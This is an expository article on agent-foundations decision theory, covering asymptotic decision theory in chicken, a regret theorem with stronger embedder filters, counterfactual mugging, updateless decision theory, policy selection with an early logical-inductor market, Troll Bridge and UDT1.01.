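This is highest at q = 0.9, where it equals 0.81. Always swerving earns 0.8. The agent that swerves 90% of the time does slightly better because it goes straight while the other driver swerves in 9% of rounds and crashes in only 1%. Adding agents with other probabilities doesn't change the result, since none of them does better than this agent under Copy.

Copy and Delusion give the same payoff when ADT drives both cars, so both pass the filter. But ADT can't settle on either.

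Suppose the market is nearly certain that ADT will use Copy. ADT then swerves 90% of the time and earns 0.81. Under Delusion, a driver who goes straight against such an opponent earns more, 0.9, so ADT switches to Delusion.

Now suppose the market is nearly certain that ADT will use Delusion. If it expects ADT to swerve more than 80% of the time, ADT goes straight, and if it expects less, ADT swerves. The probability of a swerve therefore settles at 80%, where every agent on the list earns 0.8 under Delusion. Copy still offers 0.81, so ADT switches to Copy. (Appel's post gives 0.8 as the probability of going straight, but with these payoffs it has to be the probability of swerving.)

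ADT must therefore keep choosing between the embedders in a way the market can't predict. This requires the two best payoffs to converge, because if one embedder kept a clear lead, the market could predict that ADT would use it.

Appel found one stable mixture. When ADT uses Copy, it swerves 90% of the time, and when it uses Delusion, it always goes straight. If it uses Copy with probability c, its overall probability of swerving is 0.9c, which is also what Delusion offers for going straight:

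| Chance that ADT uses Copy | Chance that ADT swerves | Going straight under Delusion | Best payoff under Copy | ADT prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | Delusion |
| 95% | 85.5% | 0.855 | 0.81 | Delusion |
| 90% | 81% | 0.81 | 0.81 | either |
| 85% | 76.5% | 0.765 | 0.81 | Copy |

The mixture is stable at 90%. Under Delusion, going straight is then worth 0.81, swerving is worth 0.8, and the random agent is worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.801. Going straight is still the best choice, but only by about 0.01.

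ADT doesn't earn 0.81, however. Both drivers use Copy in the same rounds and Delusion in the same rounds. With Copy they earn 0.81 each, and with Delusion they both go straight and crash. The average is

0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.729

This is 0.081 a round less than an argmax agent would earn if it had Copy and Copy were correct, and 0.071 less than "always swerve" earns under either embedder. Neither shortfall shrinks over time, so the regret is linear. The conflict between embedders reduces ADT's income by a tenth in chicken, compared with about 0.1 per cent for a similar conflict in Agent Simulates Predictor.

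The filter can't detect the problem because the errors concern only the agents that ADT considers copying. The market has the correct payoff for ADT itself, 0.729, and both embedders predict it when ADT is inserted.

Almost all of the loss comes from the two drivers choosing the same embedder at the same time. If each chose independently, still using Copy 90% of the time, each would swerve with probability 0.81 regardless of what the other did. The average payoff would be

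0.81 × 0.8 + 0.19 × 0.81 ≈ 0.802

Delusion would then be right that going straight earns 0.81. In the real game, ADT goes straight because of Delusion only when the other driver also goes straight.

Appel was moderately sure that this mixture is the only stable one but had no proof. Appel meant the example to test the conjecture that ADT matches the argmax agent when every embedder on the list is regret-free. At first Appel couldn't show that both embedders were regret-free, and so considered the disproof a failure, but suspected that the conjecture was false. A month later, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* reported chicken as a counterexample.

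### What Delusion recommends

Demski wrote that an agent using Copy or Delusion would not crash into itself, but in Appel's later example, Delusion leads to most of the crashes. Both claims can seem right because Delusion's recommendation depends on what the market predicts ADT will do. If the market predicts that ADT will go straight, the best response is to swerve, and Delusion looks safe. That was the situation in Appel's first argument, which also treated Delusion as a reason to swerve. If the market predicts that ADT will swerve more than 80% of the time, the best response is to go straight.

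In the later example, Copy keeps the overall probability of a swerve at 81%, just high enough for Delusion to favour going straight. Without Copy, Delusion would still lead the drivers to crash in about a fifth of rounds, because ADT would hover around an 80% chance of swerving with only the two constant agents to copy. Demski's claim therefore holds only in the weaker sense that, without Copy, the drivers wouldn't crash every time.

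The condition suggested in the comment on *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* would make it possible for ADT to settle on Copy. If the market predicts that ADT will use Copy in every round, the random agent and ADT are both valued at 0.81, which is also the actual payoff, so Copy meets the condition. Delusion fails it because it values "always straight" at 0.9. But the condition doesn't ensure that ADT will settle on Copy. In the 90% mixture, each embedder values its selected policy at 0.81 while ADT earns 0.729, so both embedders fail the condition.

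*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* attributes the problem to two different ways of estimating what going straight would earn. Inserting "always straight" into Delusion gives 0.81, because the other driver will probably be using Copy. Inserting ADT and calculating what it earns in the rounds when it uses Delusion gives about 0. The second figure better predicts what ADT will get, and the fix Appel proposes there adds a test for the gap between the two.

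## A regret guarantee under stronger tests

Chicken was a counterexample to Conjecture 1, which Appel had published a month earlier in the write-up of the revised theory. The conjecture is that ADT loses nothing in the long run by having to find the right embedder itself. Suppose every embedder on the list is regret-free, so that an argmax agent with the correct description expects to do at least as well as one with a false description. According to the conjecture, if the filter score of an embedder G on the list stays above some fixed positive number in the long run, ADT has sublinear regret on G against amG, the argmax agent that had G from the start.

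### The money pump that failed

Appel first tried to prove this with a money pump, a set of trades that yields a sure profit. Call the payoff that an embedder offers its own argmax agent, E(F(amF)), the embedder's promise. (Everything here happens within one round, so the round numbers can go.) Suppose G is the true embedder and promises 0.70, but in infinitely many rounds ADT uses another embedder F, which promises 0.90. A trader who sees this coming can make four trades, shown here with invented prices:

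| Trade | Cash |
|---|---|
| Sell a share of F(amF) | +0.90 |
| Buy a share of G(amF) | −0.60 |
| Buy a share of F(ADT) | −0.50 |
| Sell a share of G(ADT) | +0.50 |

The last two prices cancel because F and G both pass the reality filter, which makes the market's expected payoff for ADT the same under each. G(amF) can't cost more than 0.70 in the long run, because G is regret-free. So the trader gains at least 20 cents at the start, and 30 at these prices. ADT then copies amF, so the two make the same move. F(amF) therefore equals F(ADT), G(amF) equals G(ADT), and the four shares together are worth nothing. The trader keeps the 30 cents and can repeat the trades whenever F is in the lead, which no logical inductor allows.

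When several embedders are almost level, the trader can't tell which one ADT will use, and so can't tell which shares will cancel. Conditional contracts, where a contract on F is void unless ADT uses F, may not solve this problem. The trader would have to sell F(amF) at its conditional price, which could be below 0.90. In chicken, for example, going straight is priced at 0.81 under Delusion but at about 0 given that ADT uses Delusion, so the trader would make no profit.

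### Two stronger filters

*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* presented Appel's repair in October 2018. The repair uses this difference in value as grounds for rejecting an embedder. Causal decision theory (CDT) values an action by what it would bring about, while evidential decision theory (EDT) values it by the expected payoff given that one takes it. Here the CDT value is what the embedder returns for amF, and the EDT value is what it returns for ADT in the rounds when ADT uses F.

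The EDT value is the better forecast of what ADT will get, but ranking embedders by it alone would let the rich trader from the 5-and-10 problem hold F's conditional price at zero forever, because ADT would never use F and so the bets would never be settled.

Appel therefore still ranks embedders by their promises, and uses the conditional values only in two filters, each weighted by probability. Let p(F) be the market's probability that ADT uses F this round. The first filter replaces the old reality filter. An embedder F passes if

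Σ p(H) · | E(F(ADT) | ADT uses H) − E(U | ADT uses H) | < δ

where the sum runs over every embedder H on the list, U is the actual payoff and δ is the tolerance. F now has to predict ADT's payoff correctly for each embedder that ADT might use, where the old filter checked only the overall average.

Take the machine whose left button pays 0.5 and whose right button pays 0.1, and suppose that ADT is equally likely to use an embedder that leads it to press left or one that leads it to press right. An embedder that predicts 0.3 for both buttons passed the old filter perfectly. Its score on the new one is

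0.5 · |0.3 − 0.5| + 0.5 · |0.3 − 0.1| = 0.2

so it fails at any tolerance of 0.2 or less.

The second filter compares the CDT and EDT values of an embedder's own recommendation:

p(F) · | E(F(amF)) − E(F(ADT) | ADT uses F) | < δ

(This formula, like those for the theorem and its proof, is a reconstruction from the post's verbal description, so Appel's notation may differ.)

The weights matter because conditional prices are unreliable when the condition is improbable. If ADT uses F with probability 0.001, the market may be very wrong about what would follow. But payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the error changes either sum by at most 0.001. F therefore passes the second filter almost automatically, and ADT judges it by its promise, which the rich trader can't keep low. If the promise is high enough, ADT starts using F. The conditional contracts on F then start to settle, and a trader who has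 bet on wrong predictions loses money.

In chicken, Copy passes both filters, while Delusion's CDT and EDT values differ by 0.81 at the old mixture. ADT used Delusion in a tenth of rounds there, so the weighted difference is 0.081, and Delusion fails once the tolerance is below that. ADT still uses Delusion occasionally, because Delusion passes again when it is hardly ever used, and its promised payoff is then almost 0.9, against 0.81 for Copy. If the new filter scores embedders on the same sliding scale as the old one, Copy and Delusion balance when ADT uses Delusion in a share of rounds of about a ninth of the tolerance. As the tolerance shrinks, crashes become rare and the average payoff approaches 0.81.

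### The theorem and its assumptions

With these filters in place, Appel proved a version of the conjecture. Let G be an embedder on ADT's list, and suppose that:

1. The market learns the actual payoffs on average, so the mean of E(U) − U over the first T rounds goes to zero as T grows.
2. The market learns the argmax agent's payoffs on average, so the mean of E(G(amG)) − G(amG) goes to zero too.
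3. G passes the new reality filter, with a score that approaches 1.
4. G passes the second filter, also with a score that approaches 1.

Then ADT has sublinear regret against the argmax agent for G:

lim sup (T → ∞) of the mean of G(amG) − U over the first T rounds ≤ 0

The guarantee no longer requires the embedders to be regret-free, but it does require the four assumptions, some of which are harder to accept than others.

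The third follows if the payoffs come from running G on ADT with fresh random bits, and if both the payoff and ADT's action appear promptly on the market's list of established facts. To show this, Appel adapts the earlier convergence proof, using traders who stake a fraction of their current wealth on each bet (Kelly betting) and so never go broke.

An embedder can describe the facts accurately and still fail the fourth condition, as Delusion does for two ADT drivers playing chicken. Appel observes that in the known toy examples of this kind, another embedder describes the facts equally well and passes, as Copy does in chicken. This observation covers only a few games and is not a general proof.

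The second assumption can fail if payoffs come in clusters. Suppose one hard-to-compute digit fixes the argmax agent's payoff at 0 or 1 for all of rounds 100 to 999, another does so for rounds 1,000 to 9,999, and so on, and nobody finishes computing a digit until its block is over. The market prices every payoff in a block at 0.5 and is off by 0.5 each time. At the end of a block, nine tenths of all the rounds so far belong to it, so the average error is at least 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 at the end of every block, however long the game lasts.

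The first assumption is more plausible, since ADT's own payoff is public by the next round. But Appel couldn't derive it for an ordinary logical inductor, because a trader may not have access to its worst-case loss, which it needs to size its bets. If the market gave each trader that figure, the assumption would follow from a Kelly-betting argument.

### The proof

The first two assumptions let us work with expectations instead of payoffs, so it is enough to show that E(G(amG)) − E(U) has a long-run upper limit of zero or less. Suppose it doesn't. Then for some fixed ε > 0, the true embedder's promise exceeds the market's forecast of ADT's payoff by more than ε in infinitely many rounds.

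We call an embedder plausible in a given round if ADT uses it with probability above a small threshold, say ε/(4n) for a list of n embedders. The rest have a combined probability of at most ε/4, so leaving them out changes little.

*In all but finitely many of these rounds, no plausible embedder clearly fails a filter.* If a plausible embedder F clearly fails, its score is zero. G's score is near 1, and its promised payoff in these rounds is more than ε, since payoffs can't be negative. So ADT certainly won't use F. A trader can see this from the prices and sell shares in "ADT uses F" for at least ε/4n each, and those shares will turn out worthless. If this happened infinitely often, the trader would make unlimited money.

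*Split ADT's expected payoff by the embedder it uses.* In the limit,

E(U) ≈ Σ p(F) · E(U | ADT uses F)

This is an identity for ordinary probabilities. A market's prices needn't satisfy it on any particular day, but its two sides represent provably equal quantities, and a logical inductor learns such equalities.

*Replace each term.* By the reality filter, E(U | ADT uses F) is close to E(F(ADT) | ADT uses F), once we multiply both by p(F). By the second filter, that is close to F's promise. So

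E(U) ≈ Σ p(F) · E(F(amF))

ADT uses the embedder with the highest product of score and promise. No score exceeds 1 and G's approaches 1, so any embedder chosen over G must have a promise at least about as high as G's. If a plausible embedder's promise were clearly lower, a trader could again bet that ADT would not use it. Every promise in the sum is therefore at least about E(G(amG)), and the probabilities of the plausible embedders add up to nearly 1. So E(U) is at least E(G(amG)) minus errors that eventually total less than ε, which contradicts the assumption.

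The proof needs only a part of the reality filter, namely how well F predicts the payoff when ADT uses F itself. Appel notes that a single test would therefore do:

p(F) · | E(F(amF)) − E(U | ADT uses F) | < δ

The single test checks whether an embedder's promise holds when ADT relies on that embedder. Appel kept the longer version because an embedder can also be wrong about what happens when ADT uses a rival, and the single test would miss those errors.

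### Three embedders with numbers

Suppose the list contains G, F and H. All three predict ADT's own payoffs correctly, so they pass the reality filter, but F and H promise more than ADT gets when it uses them. The first two columns of numbers are fixed, and the last two show how often ADT can use each embedder at two different tolerances.

| Embedder | Promise | ADT's payoff when it uses this embedder | Share of rounds, δ = 0.3 | Share of rounds, δ = 0.03 |
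|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (true) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 75% | 97.5% |
| F | 0.75 | 0.55 | 10% | 1% |
| H | 0.80 | 0.55 | 15% | 1.5% |

At a tolerance of 0.3, F's weighted difference is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, so its score is 1 − 0.02/0.3, or about 0.933, and 0.933 × 0.75 = 0.70. H's weighted difference is 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375, so its score is 0.875, and 0.875 × 0.80 = 0.70. G has a perfect score and promises 0.70. Because F, G and H tie at 0.70, the market can't predict which one ADT will use.

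ADT's expected payoff is

0.75 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.55 = 0.6625

Replacing the payoffs with the promises raises the sum by the two weighted differences, 0.02 + 0.0375 = 0.0575, to 0.72. Since no promise is below 0.70, the new sum can't be either, so ADT must earn at least 0.70 − 0.0575 = 0.6425. It earns 0.6625, which is 0.0375 less than the argmax agent.

At a tolerance of 0.03, F and H are as misleading as before, but ADT can use them only a tenth as often before their scores drop. ADT now earns 0.69625, a shortfall of 0.00375. So the theorem doesn't require ADT to find out that F and H are wrong and discard them for good.

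These figures suggest that the tolerance should shrink quickly, but G also has to stay within it. The theorem assumes that G's scores approach 1 but gives no rate.

### Lists that grow

A fixed list is a severe restriction, because the guarantee applies only if somebody has already thought of a suitable embedder. Appel hoped for a stronger result, in which ADT slowly adds embedders over time. It would then eventually act on the true description of any sufficiently well-behaved computable problem. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* describes four obstacles to this result.

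One problem is in the step that splits the expected payoff by embedder. The theorem showing that the market learns this equality covers only combinations of shares whose total size stays below a fixed bound. With n embedders, the combination contains about n shares, so it eventually exceeds the bound as the list of embedders grows.

Another problem is that the trader who bets against failing embedders is guaranteed only ε/4n per bet, which shrinks as n grows. Suppose the list gains one embedder per round and the trader finds an opportunity only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. If it earns only the minimum each time, its total profit is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. A logical inductor permits a finite profit, so the proof does not reach a contradiction. Appel suspected that one could avoid this problem by showing that the total probability of all clearly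 failing embedders goes to zero, without bounding each one.

The errors also add up across embedders. Each may be off by up to the tolerance δ on the second filter, so n embedders may be off by nδ in total. With 1,000 embedders and a δ of 0.001, the total could reach 1, the whole range of payoffs. If the list gains an embedder every round, δ has to shrink faster than 1/t.

That worsens the last obstacle, the unknown rate at which a true embedder becomes able to pass the filters. The tolerance can't safely shrink faster than that rate, and the list can't grow faster than the tolerance allows. Growing the list might also break the original proof that the true embedder's gap goes to zero, a proof Appel had not checked thoroughly.

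Appel's later paper with Vanessa Kosoy, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), relaxes the demand for a true description in a different way. A model in their framework assigns each decision a set of probability distributions over outcomes. An adversary may pick any distribution from the set each time, and may take the history into account. For instance, a model might specify only that a button pays between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. Such a model can be correct while leaving much of the world undescribed, so it is easier to have a correct model among one's candidates. Appel and Kosoy derive regret bounds for such models, but these models aren't embedders, and the bounds don't remove any of the four obstacles for ADT.

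### Agent Simulates Predictor under the second filter

The only commenter on Appel's post questions whether the guarantee is worth having. Matching the argmax agent for the true embedder is useful only if that agent does well, and in the evil problem it finds an empty box every time. The commenter would rather compare ADT with other agents in general, as the original theorem was meant to do.

The commenter also knew of no problem in which the repaired ADT does better than an agent that compares its own actions. Suppose one embedder on the list returns the market's expected payoff for each action. It passes both filters. Any rival that ADT uses regularly must also pass the second filter, so the payoff it predicts must match what ADT gets by following its recommendation. The first embedder predicts the same payoff for that action. Since it recommends whichever action has the highest predicted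 payoff, the rival's prediction can't be higher than the one for the action the first embedder recommends.

If this is right, the second filter could take away ADT's main success. We can check this in Appel's version of Agent Simulates Predictor. Let p be the market's probability that ADT takes action 1. The embedder M, which changes only the move, assigns action 2 a payoff of 1,000 + 1,000,000p dollars. ADT receives exactly that when it uses M, so M always passes the filter. The embedder F, which also changes the prediction, assigns "always 1" a payoff of 1,000,000 dollars. But ADT receives only 1,000,000p dollars when it uses F, because the prediction is about ADT as a whole. ADT uses F with probability p, so F's weighted difference is p(1 − p) million dollars.

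With a tolerance of 0.05 and the sliding scale, the scores and promises give:

| Market's probability of action 1 | F's weighted difference | F: score × promise | M: score × promise | ADT uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0099 | $802,000 | $991,000 | M |
| 50% | 0.25 | $0 | $501,000 | M |
| 5% | 0.0475 | $50,000 | $51,000 | M |
| 1% | 0.0099 | $802,000 | $11,000 | F |

Whenever the probability is above about 5%, ADT uses M and takes action 2. The probability therefore settles near 5%, and ADT earns about 51,000 dollars a round, compared with about 999,000 under the original filter with the same two embedders. A smaller tolerance reduces earnings further because the probability settles near the tolerance. As the tolerance approaches zero, ADT's earnings fall toward 1,000 dollars a round, the same as the exploring agent's.

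None of this contradicts the theorem. If F is the true description, it violates the fourth assumption, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. The theorem does apply to M, and ADT matches the argmax agent for M, which also takes action 2. If F were the only description on the list, ADT would still earn the million.

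## Choosing a policy before thinking further

ADT fails in counterfactual mugging even when the agent's list contains only the true description, because the agent knows too much by the time it compares its options. Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. The predictor flips a coin and asks the agent for money only if it lands tails, but rewards the agent for being willing to pay only if it lands heads.

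### A bit the agent already knows

Garrabrant's version replaces the coin with a bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent learns b and then takes 5 or 10. The predictor has far more computing power than the agent but doesn't learn b until much later. With Q for the predictor's probabilities, the payoff is

U = (A + b · 100 · Q(A = 5 given b = 0)) / 1000

When b is 0, the agent receives only A/1000. When b is 1, it also receives up to 0.1, depending on how likely the predictor thinks it is that the agent would have taken 5 if b had been 0. "Paying" here means taking 5 when b is 0, which lowers the agent's payoff by 0.005.

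| Policy | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 if b = 0, 10 if b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Always 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Always 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

An agent that knows b and compares its own actions takes 10 every time. If b is 0, taking 5 only loses money. If b is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if b had been 0. It therefore averages 0.010. Exploration doesn't help, even though this predictor can foresee it, because taking 5 loses money in rounds where b is 0, while the reward comes in rounds where b is 1.

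Before learning b, the same agent would want to commit to taking 5 when b is 0. Garrabrant considered this a bad sign for any decision theory, since an agent that could modify itself would replace the theory. He also thought the problem was common in ordinary life. People who refuse to answer questions only when they have a secret reveal by refusing that they have one, so refusing can be worthwhile even with nothing to hide, although it does some social harm.

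Now suppose ADT has all three policies on its list and a correct embedder, which inserts each policy into both the move and the prediction. When b is 1, the market values the policies at 0.110, 0.105 and 0.010, so ADT copies the first and takes 10. When b is 0, the market values them at 0.005, 0.005 and 0.010, so ADT copies "always 10". ADT therefore copies the first policy, which is the best overall, only in rounds where this requires no sacrifice. The predictor foresees this, so ADT earns 0.0475 less per round than the first policy would.

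### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory avoids this loss by judging choices from the standpoint the agent had before its observation. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) described the original form, in which the agent is a program S whose input contains all its memories and sensory data. S considers a range of programs that might describe the world, finds where they depend on its output for the present input, and picks the output with the best expected result across all of them. It does not first discard the worlds its observation rules out.

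In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100. If a coin lands heads, the predictor asks for all of it. If the coin lands tails, the predictor adds $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would pay on heads. An agent that pays ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses always has $100. An agent that has seen heads still takes the tails case into account, because its output for the input "heads" affects the prediction in that case.

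This rule picks one output for one input, and Dai later found a case where that isn't enough. Two copies of an agent get the numbers 1 and 2, and each must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets ten dollars if their choices differ. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will choose the opposite of whatever it chooses, A and B look equally good, so it might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A.

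The remedy is for each copy to choose a complete policy first and look up its own number afterwards. Of the four possible policies, "A for 1, B for 2" and "B for 1, A for 2" both win. The copies break the tie the same way, so they choose the same policy and, because their numbers differ, make different choices.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call choosing a policy before making an observation "policy selection" and trace the idea to David Gauthier's work in 1994. They argue that it can't do worse than choosing after the observation, because a policy can specify any response to any observation. Their example is a blackmailer who can release a computer virus that would cost an agent at least $150 million, and who demands $100 million to stop it. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper. But the blackmailer releases it only when confident that the agent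 will pay, so an agent with a policy of refusing never faces the demand.

An agent that chooses a policy must also treat its choice as the output of every copy of its program, much as the embedder F changed the prediction along with the move in Agent Simulates Predictor. Otherwise, if the blackmailer predicts the agent from an old copy of its code, the agent will treat the old copy's behaviour as fixed and still pay.

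Policy selection also takes a lot of computation. After ten yes-or-no observations, there are 1,024 possible histories. With two actions available after each, there are 2^1,024 policies for that one decision, a number with 309 digits. The agent needs beliefs about how well each policy would do, and Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that supplied them. A logical inductor could supply them instead, but it doesn't get its later probabilities by conditioning a fixed prior on new facts, so an agent can't recover its earlier beliefs by ignoring an observation.

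### A short run to choose and a long run to act

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed consulting an earlier state of the same market. In round n, the agent first runs its logical inductor only to day f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n, for instance log n. It uses those early prices to choose a policy. Here a policy is a program that takes the full day-n prices and returns an action. The agent then computes those prices and runs the policy on them. With m = f(n):

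best(n) = the available policy p with the highest Eₘ(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p)

policy(n) = a random policy in exploration rounds, and best(n) otherwise

A(n) = the action that policy(n) returns when given the prices Pₙ

The first line refers to an unspecified round x because n may be too large for the early market to trade sentences about it. The market instead estimates how a policy would do in *some* round whose early stage is day m. For example, if f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down, the prices on day 19 guide the choice of policy for every round from 524,288 to 1,048,575. This loses little, because the policy can take the exact round into account once it runs.

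The agent still explores, but it does so by trying policies. The early market can't predict the exploration rounds, so contracts on every available policy sometimes settle. A predictor with more computing time can predict these rounds and respond to the policy the agent is trying.

The set of available policies has to grow to eventually include the best one, but it must grow slowly. If it grew too fast, most policies in it would have inaccurate estimates, and the market would usually have overrated the policy with the highest estimate. Demski argued that with slow enough growth, a trader could profit from repeated overrating by betting against all the top-rated policies. He expected that a suitable growth rate exists but did not work it out.

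In Garrabrant's problem, an early market whose prices don't yet reveal whether b is 0 or 1 values the three policies at 0.0575, 0.055 and 0.010. The agent commits to the first policy, learns b from later prices, and takes 5 when b is 0.

Demski thought this recovered what people had hoped for from ADT. The early market's probabilities don't yet settle what the agent or the predictor will do, so they can represent the prediction as depending on the policy. This lets the early market serve as an embedder, so nobody has to supply a list of embedders.

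One of ADT's inventors suggested a similar change to ADT in the comments on Appel's write-up. The agent would use little computation to choose which agent to copy and much more to run it. This version would still need a correct embedder. Given one, and a market too weak to determine b, ADT would compare the averages in the last column of the table and copy the best policy in every round. The inventor called the idea somewhat unsatisfying because there is no standard way to decide how much less computation the choice should get.

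### Which problems it solves

Demski works through several problems, mostly arguing informally about what the agent does in the long run. In the 5-and-10 problem, exploration corrects any false belief about the policy of taking 10. In a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin flip with a mathematical fact, the agent pays as long as the fact is too hard for the market to work out by day f(n).

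In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor runs the market up to day g(n), which is before day n. If f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can work out which policy the agent will choose, so the agent does best by choosing a policy that predictably takes one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box, the best policy does so slightly more than 95% of the time.

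In XOR Blackmail, the early market's probabilities are accurate enough to show that paying when the letter arrives doesn't change the chance of termites, so the agent chooses a policy of not paying.

The choice of policy can depend heavily on what information the early market has. In one example, someone builds an agent to plant flowers but runs it only after checking that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant, but it prefers planting to never existing. If the early market leaves open whether the agent exists, planting looks worthwhile. But if the list of established facts already includes the agent's sensory data or axioms about itself, the agent's existence is settled, and planting seems only to make the agent worse off.

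The analysis of the prisoner's dilemma is more speculative. Demski considered a policy of cooperating with a probability slightly above the market's probability that the other player cooperates. If two players with this policy each added five percentage points, a starting probability of 50% would rise to 55%, then 60%, and so on up to full cooperation. This is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain by cooperating slightly less often than the other. Demski thought behaviour might still stay close to this policy.

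### Troll Bridge

Demski is fairly sure that the method fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent should cross whenever it isn't exploring, but Demski sketches a proof that it eventually stops doing so.

Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses in round n, it gets 0", and suppose the early market has a proof of C. For large n, the market's prices reflect that proof, so the best policy is to stay and collect 5. The agent then crosses only when exploring, and the troll makes its payoff 0 when it does, so C is true. So if C is provable, C is true. The agent can follow the same reasoning, so by Löb's theorem, which also caused trouble in the 5-and-10 problem, C is provable. The agent therefore stays off the bridge except when exploring.

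Choosing a smaller f(n) only delays this. As long as f(n) keeps growing, the early market eventually reaches the proof.

Demski had not checked the sketch in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in a comment. Christiano suggested working out what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's money wanted to cross. Demski replied that the trader would immediately lose all its money in a market where the price of a statement jumps to a dollar as soon as a proof appears. He agreed that the argument needed a more thorough check.

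It is also largely unclear whether an agent would want to keep using the method. For a problem with many steps, the agent could choose one policy at the start and follow it throughout. It might then have no reason to replace that policy, since the policy could use the market to predict what a rival policy would do and copy it. But the agent would be stuck with a choice it made after very little thought. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without regretting its earlier choices, and he doubted that his approach would produce one.

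### When to stop the short run

All these successes depend on f(n), and Demski gives no principled way to choose it. He calls the method "a dirty trick" for this reason.

Suppose the market takes 100 days to produce good estimates for different policies. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent makes its first sensible choice in round 2^100, a number with 31 digits. If f(n) is the square root of n, that happens in round 10,000. But by round 1,000,000, the early market has run for 1,000 days, and the agent refuses to pay in any counterfactual mugging whose coin it can work out in that time. With a slower-growing f(n), the agent would pay in more of these cases, but it would choose policies while the market still assigns significant probability to absurd possibilities.

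Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the beginning and immediately decide what to do about them. Demski answered that the market's initial beliefs would be too poor for the agent to recognise the problems. He also did not think that information divides neatly into facts to use and facts to ignore. A policy is more flexible because it can specify a response to each fact.

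Years later, Richard Ngo suggested adding an even earlier stage. The agent would use the market on day f(f(n)) to decide how to use the market on day f(n) to choose an action. With the base-2 logarithm, the choice in round 1,000,000 would start with the market on day 4. Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but base the first decision on an even less informed market. He considered the general problem unsolvable because an agent can know which information to ignore only if it has already thought about that information or was lucky in its starting beliefs.

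That seems right if one wants a cut-off that works for every possible problem, but a cut-off could still work well in the problems an agent is likely to meet. Demski takes a similar view in his reply to Ngo, where he says he would rather find a method that respects human intuitions about what to ignore. An agent that ignores too much could hand control to beings that don't exist, and one that ignores too little could miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

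### Letting the question set the thinking time

Appel's series *UDT1.01* (2024) looks for a less arbitrary limit. One of its test cases is counterlogical mugging, in which the predictor uses a digit of π as its coin. The predictor says that before it knew the trillionth digit, it committed to asking the agent for 10 dollars if the digit was even, and to paying the agent 100 dollars if the digit was odd and the agent would have paid on even. The digit turns out to be even. Before anyone knew the digit, a policy of paying was worth 45 dollars more on average than refusing, although the case in which the agent wins is logically impossible.

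Appel thinks an agent should pay here but not if the predictor uses the third digit of π, which everyone knows is 4. To separate the two cases, he proposes giving the agent thinking time in proportion to the length of the question. The number one trillion has 13 digits and one quadrillion has 16, so the agent gets only about a quarter more time for a digit a thousand times further along. In both cases the agent has far too little time to compute the digit, so it pays. If the question is whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent can tell immediately and keeps its money.

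The rule makes the answer depend on how the predictor states the problem. If the predictor expressed "the billionth digit" by reading out a billion ones, the agent would have time to compute the digit while listening and would refuse to pay. A commenter objected that the answer should depend on whether one believes that the predictor hadn't worked out the digit beforehand and would have paid, not on how hard the digit is to compute. The objection affects the test case more than the rule, because an agent that trusts the predictor still has to decide which of its own beliefs to use.

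An ordinary logical inductor can't easily answer such questions one at a time, because the price of one sentence may depend on the prices of many others. Appel's remedy is to let a trader's orders for a sentence depend only on the prices of sentences no longer than it, and to make traders budget separately for longer sentences. An early market can then price a single long sentence on request. But traders who bet on extremely long sentences may wait a long time for their money, so early prices for very remote situations can still be useless.

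### Deferring to an earlier self

Another general argument against deciding early is that the agent may know more later. If one of two buttons is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, and the agent will know tomorrow which is which, choosing today yields 0.5 on average and waiting yields 1. Appel's *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* explains that this argument assumes that committing to an action now is worth no more than the agent expects its later self to think that action is worth. The assumption fails against an opponent who can see a commitment made today but can't predict a choice made tomorrow, such as a driver in chicken who sees that the other driver has locked their steering wheel.

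UDT1.01 therefore uses different beliefs for different effects of an action. For effects on the future, the agent uses its current beliefs. For effects on the past through a predictor's forecast of the action, it uses the beliefs of the earlier self that the forecast affected. For effects on alternatives that didn't happen, it uses the beliefs of its most recent self that didn't yet know which way things would go. Another term corrects for cases where an earlier self expected a later self to make predictable mistakes.

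In Garrabrant's problem, the relevant self is the agent just before it learned b. That self gives each value of b a probability of one half, so taking 5 when b is 0 loses an expected 0.0025 and gains 0.05, and the agent takes 5. Nobody has to fix a day f(n) in advance, because the cut-off is the moment the agent learned b.

The agent adds these effects together, so the effects on the future can outweigh an earlier commitment if they turn out to be far larger than its earlier self expected.

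Appel proved an optimality result for UDT1.01 but thought the assumptions were worryingly strong, and could not get the algorithm to work when a logical inductor supplied its beliefs. The series lists five of its ten planned posts, and the algorithm was planned for the eighth.

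## Choosing whom to follow from observed payoffs

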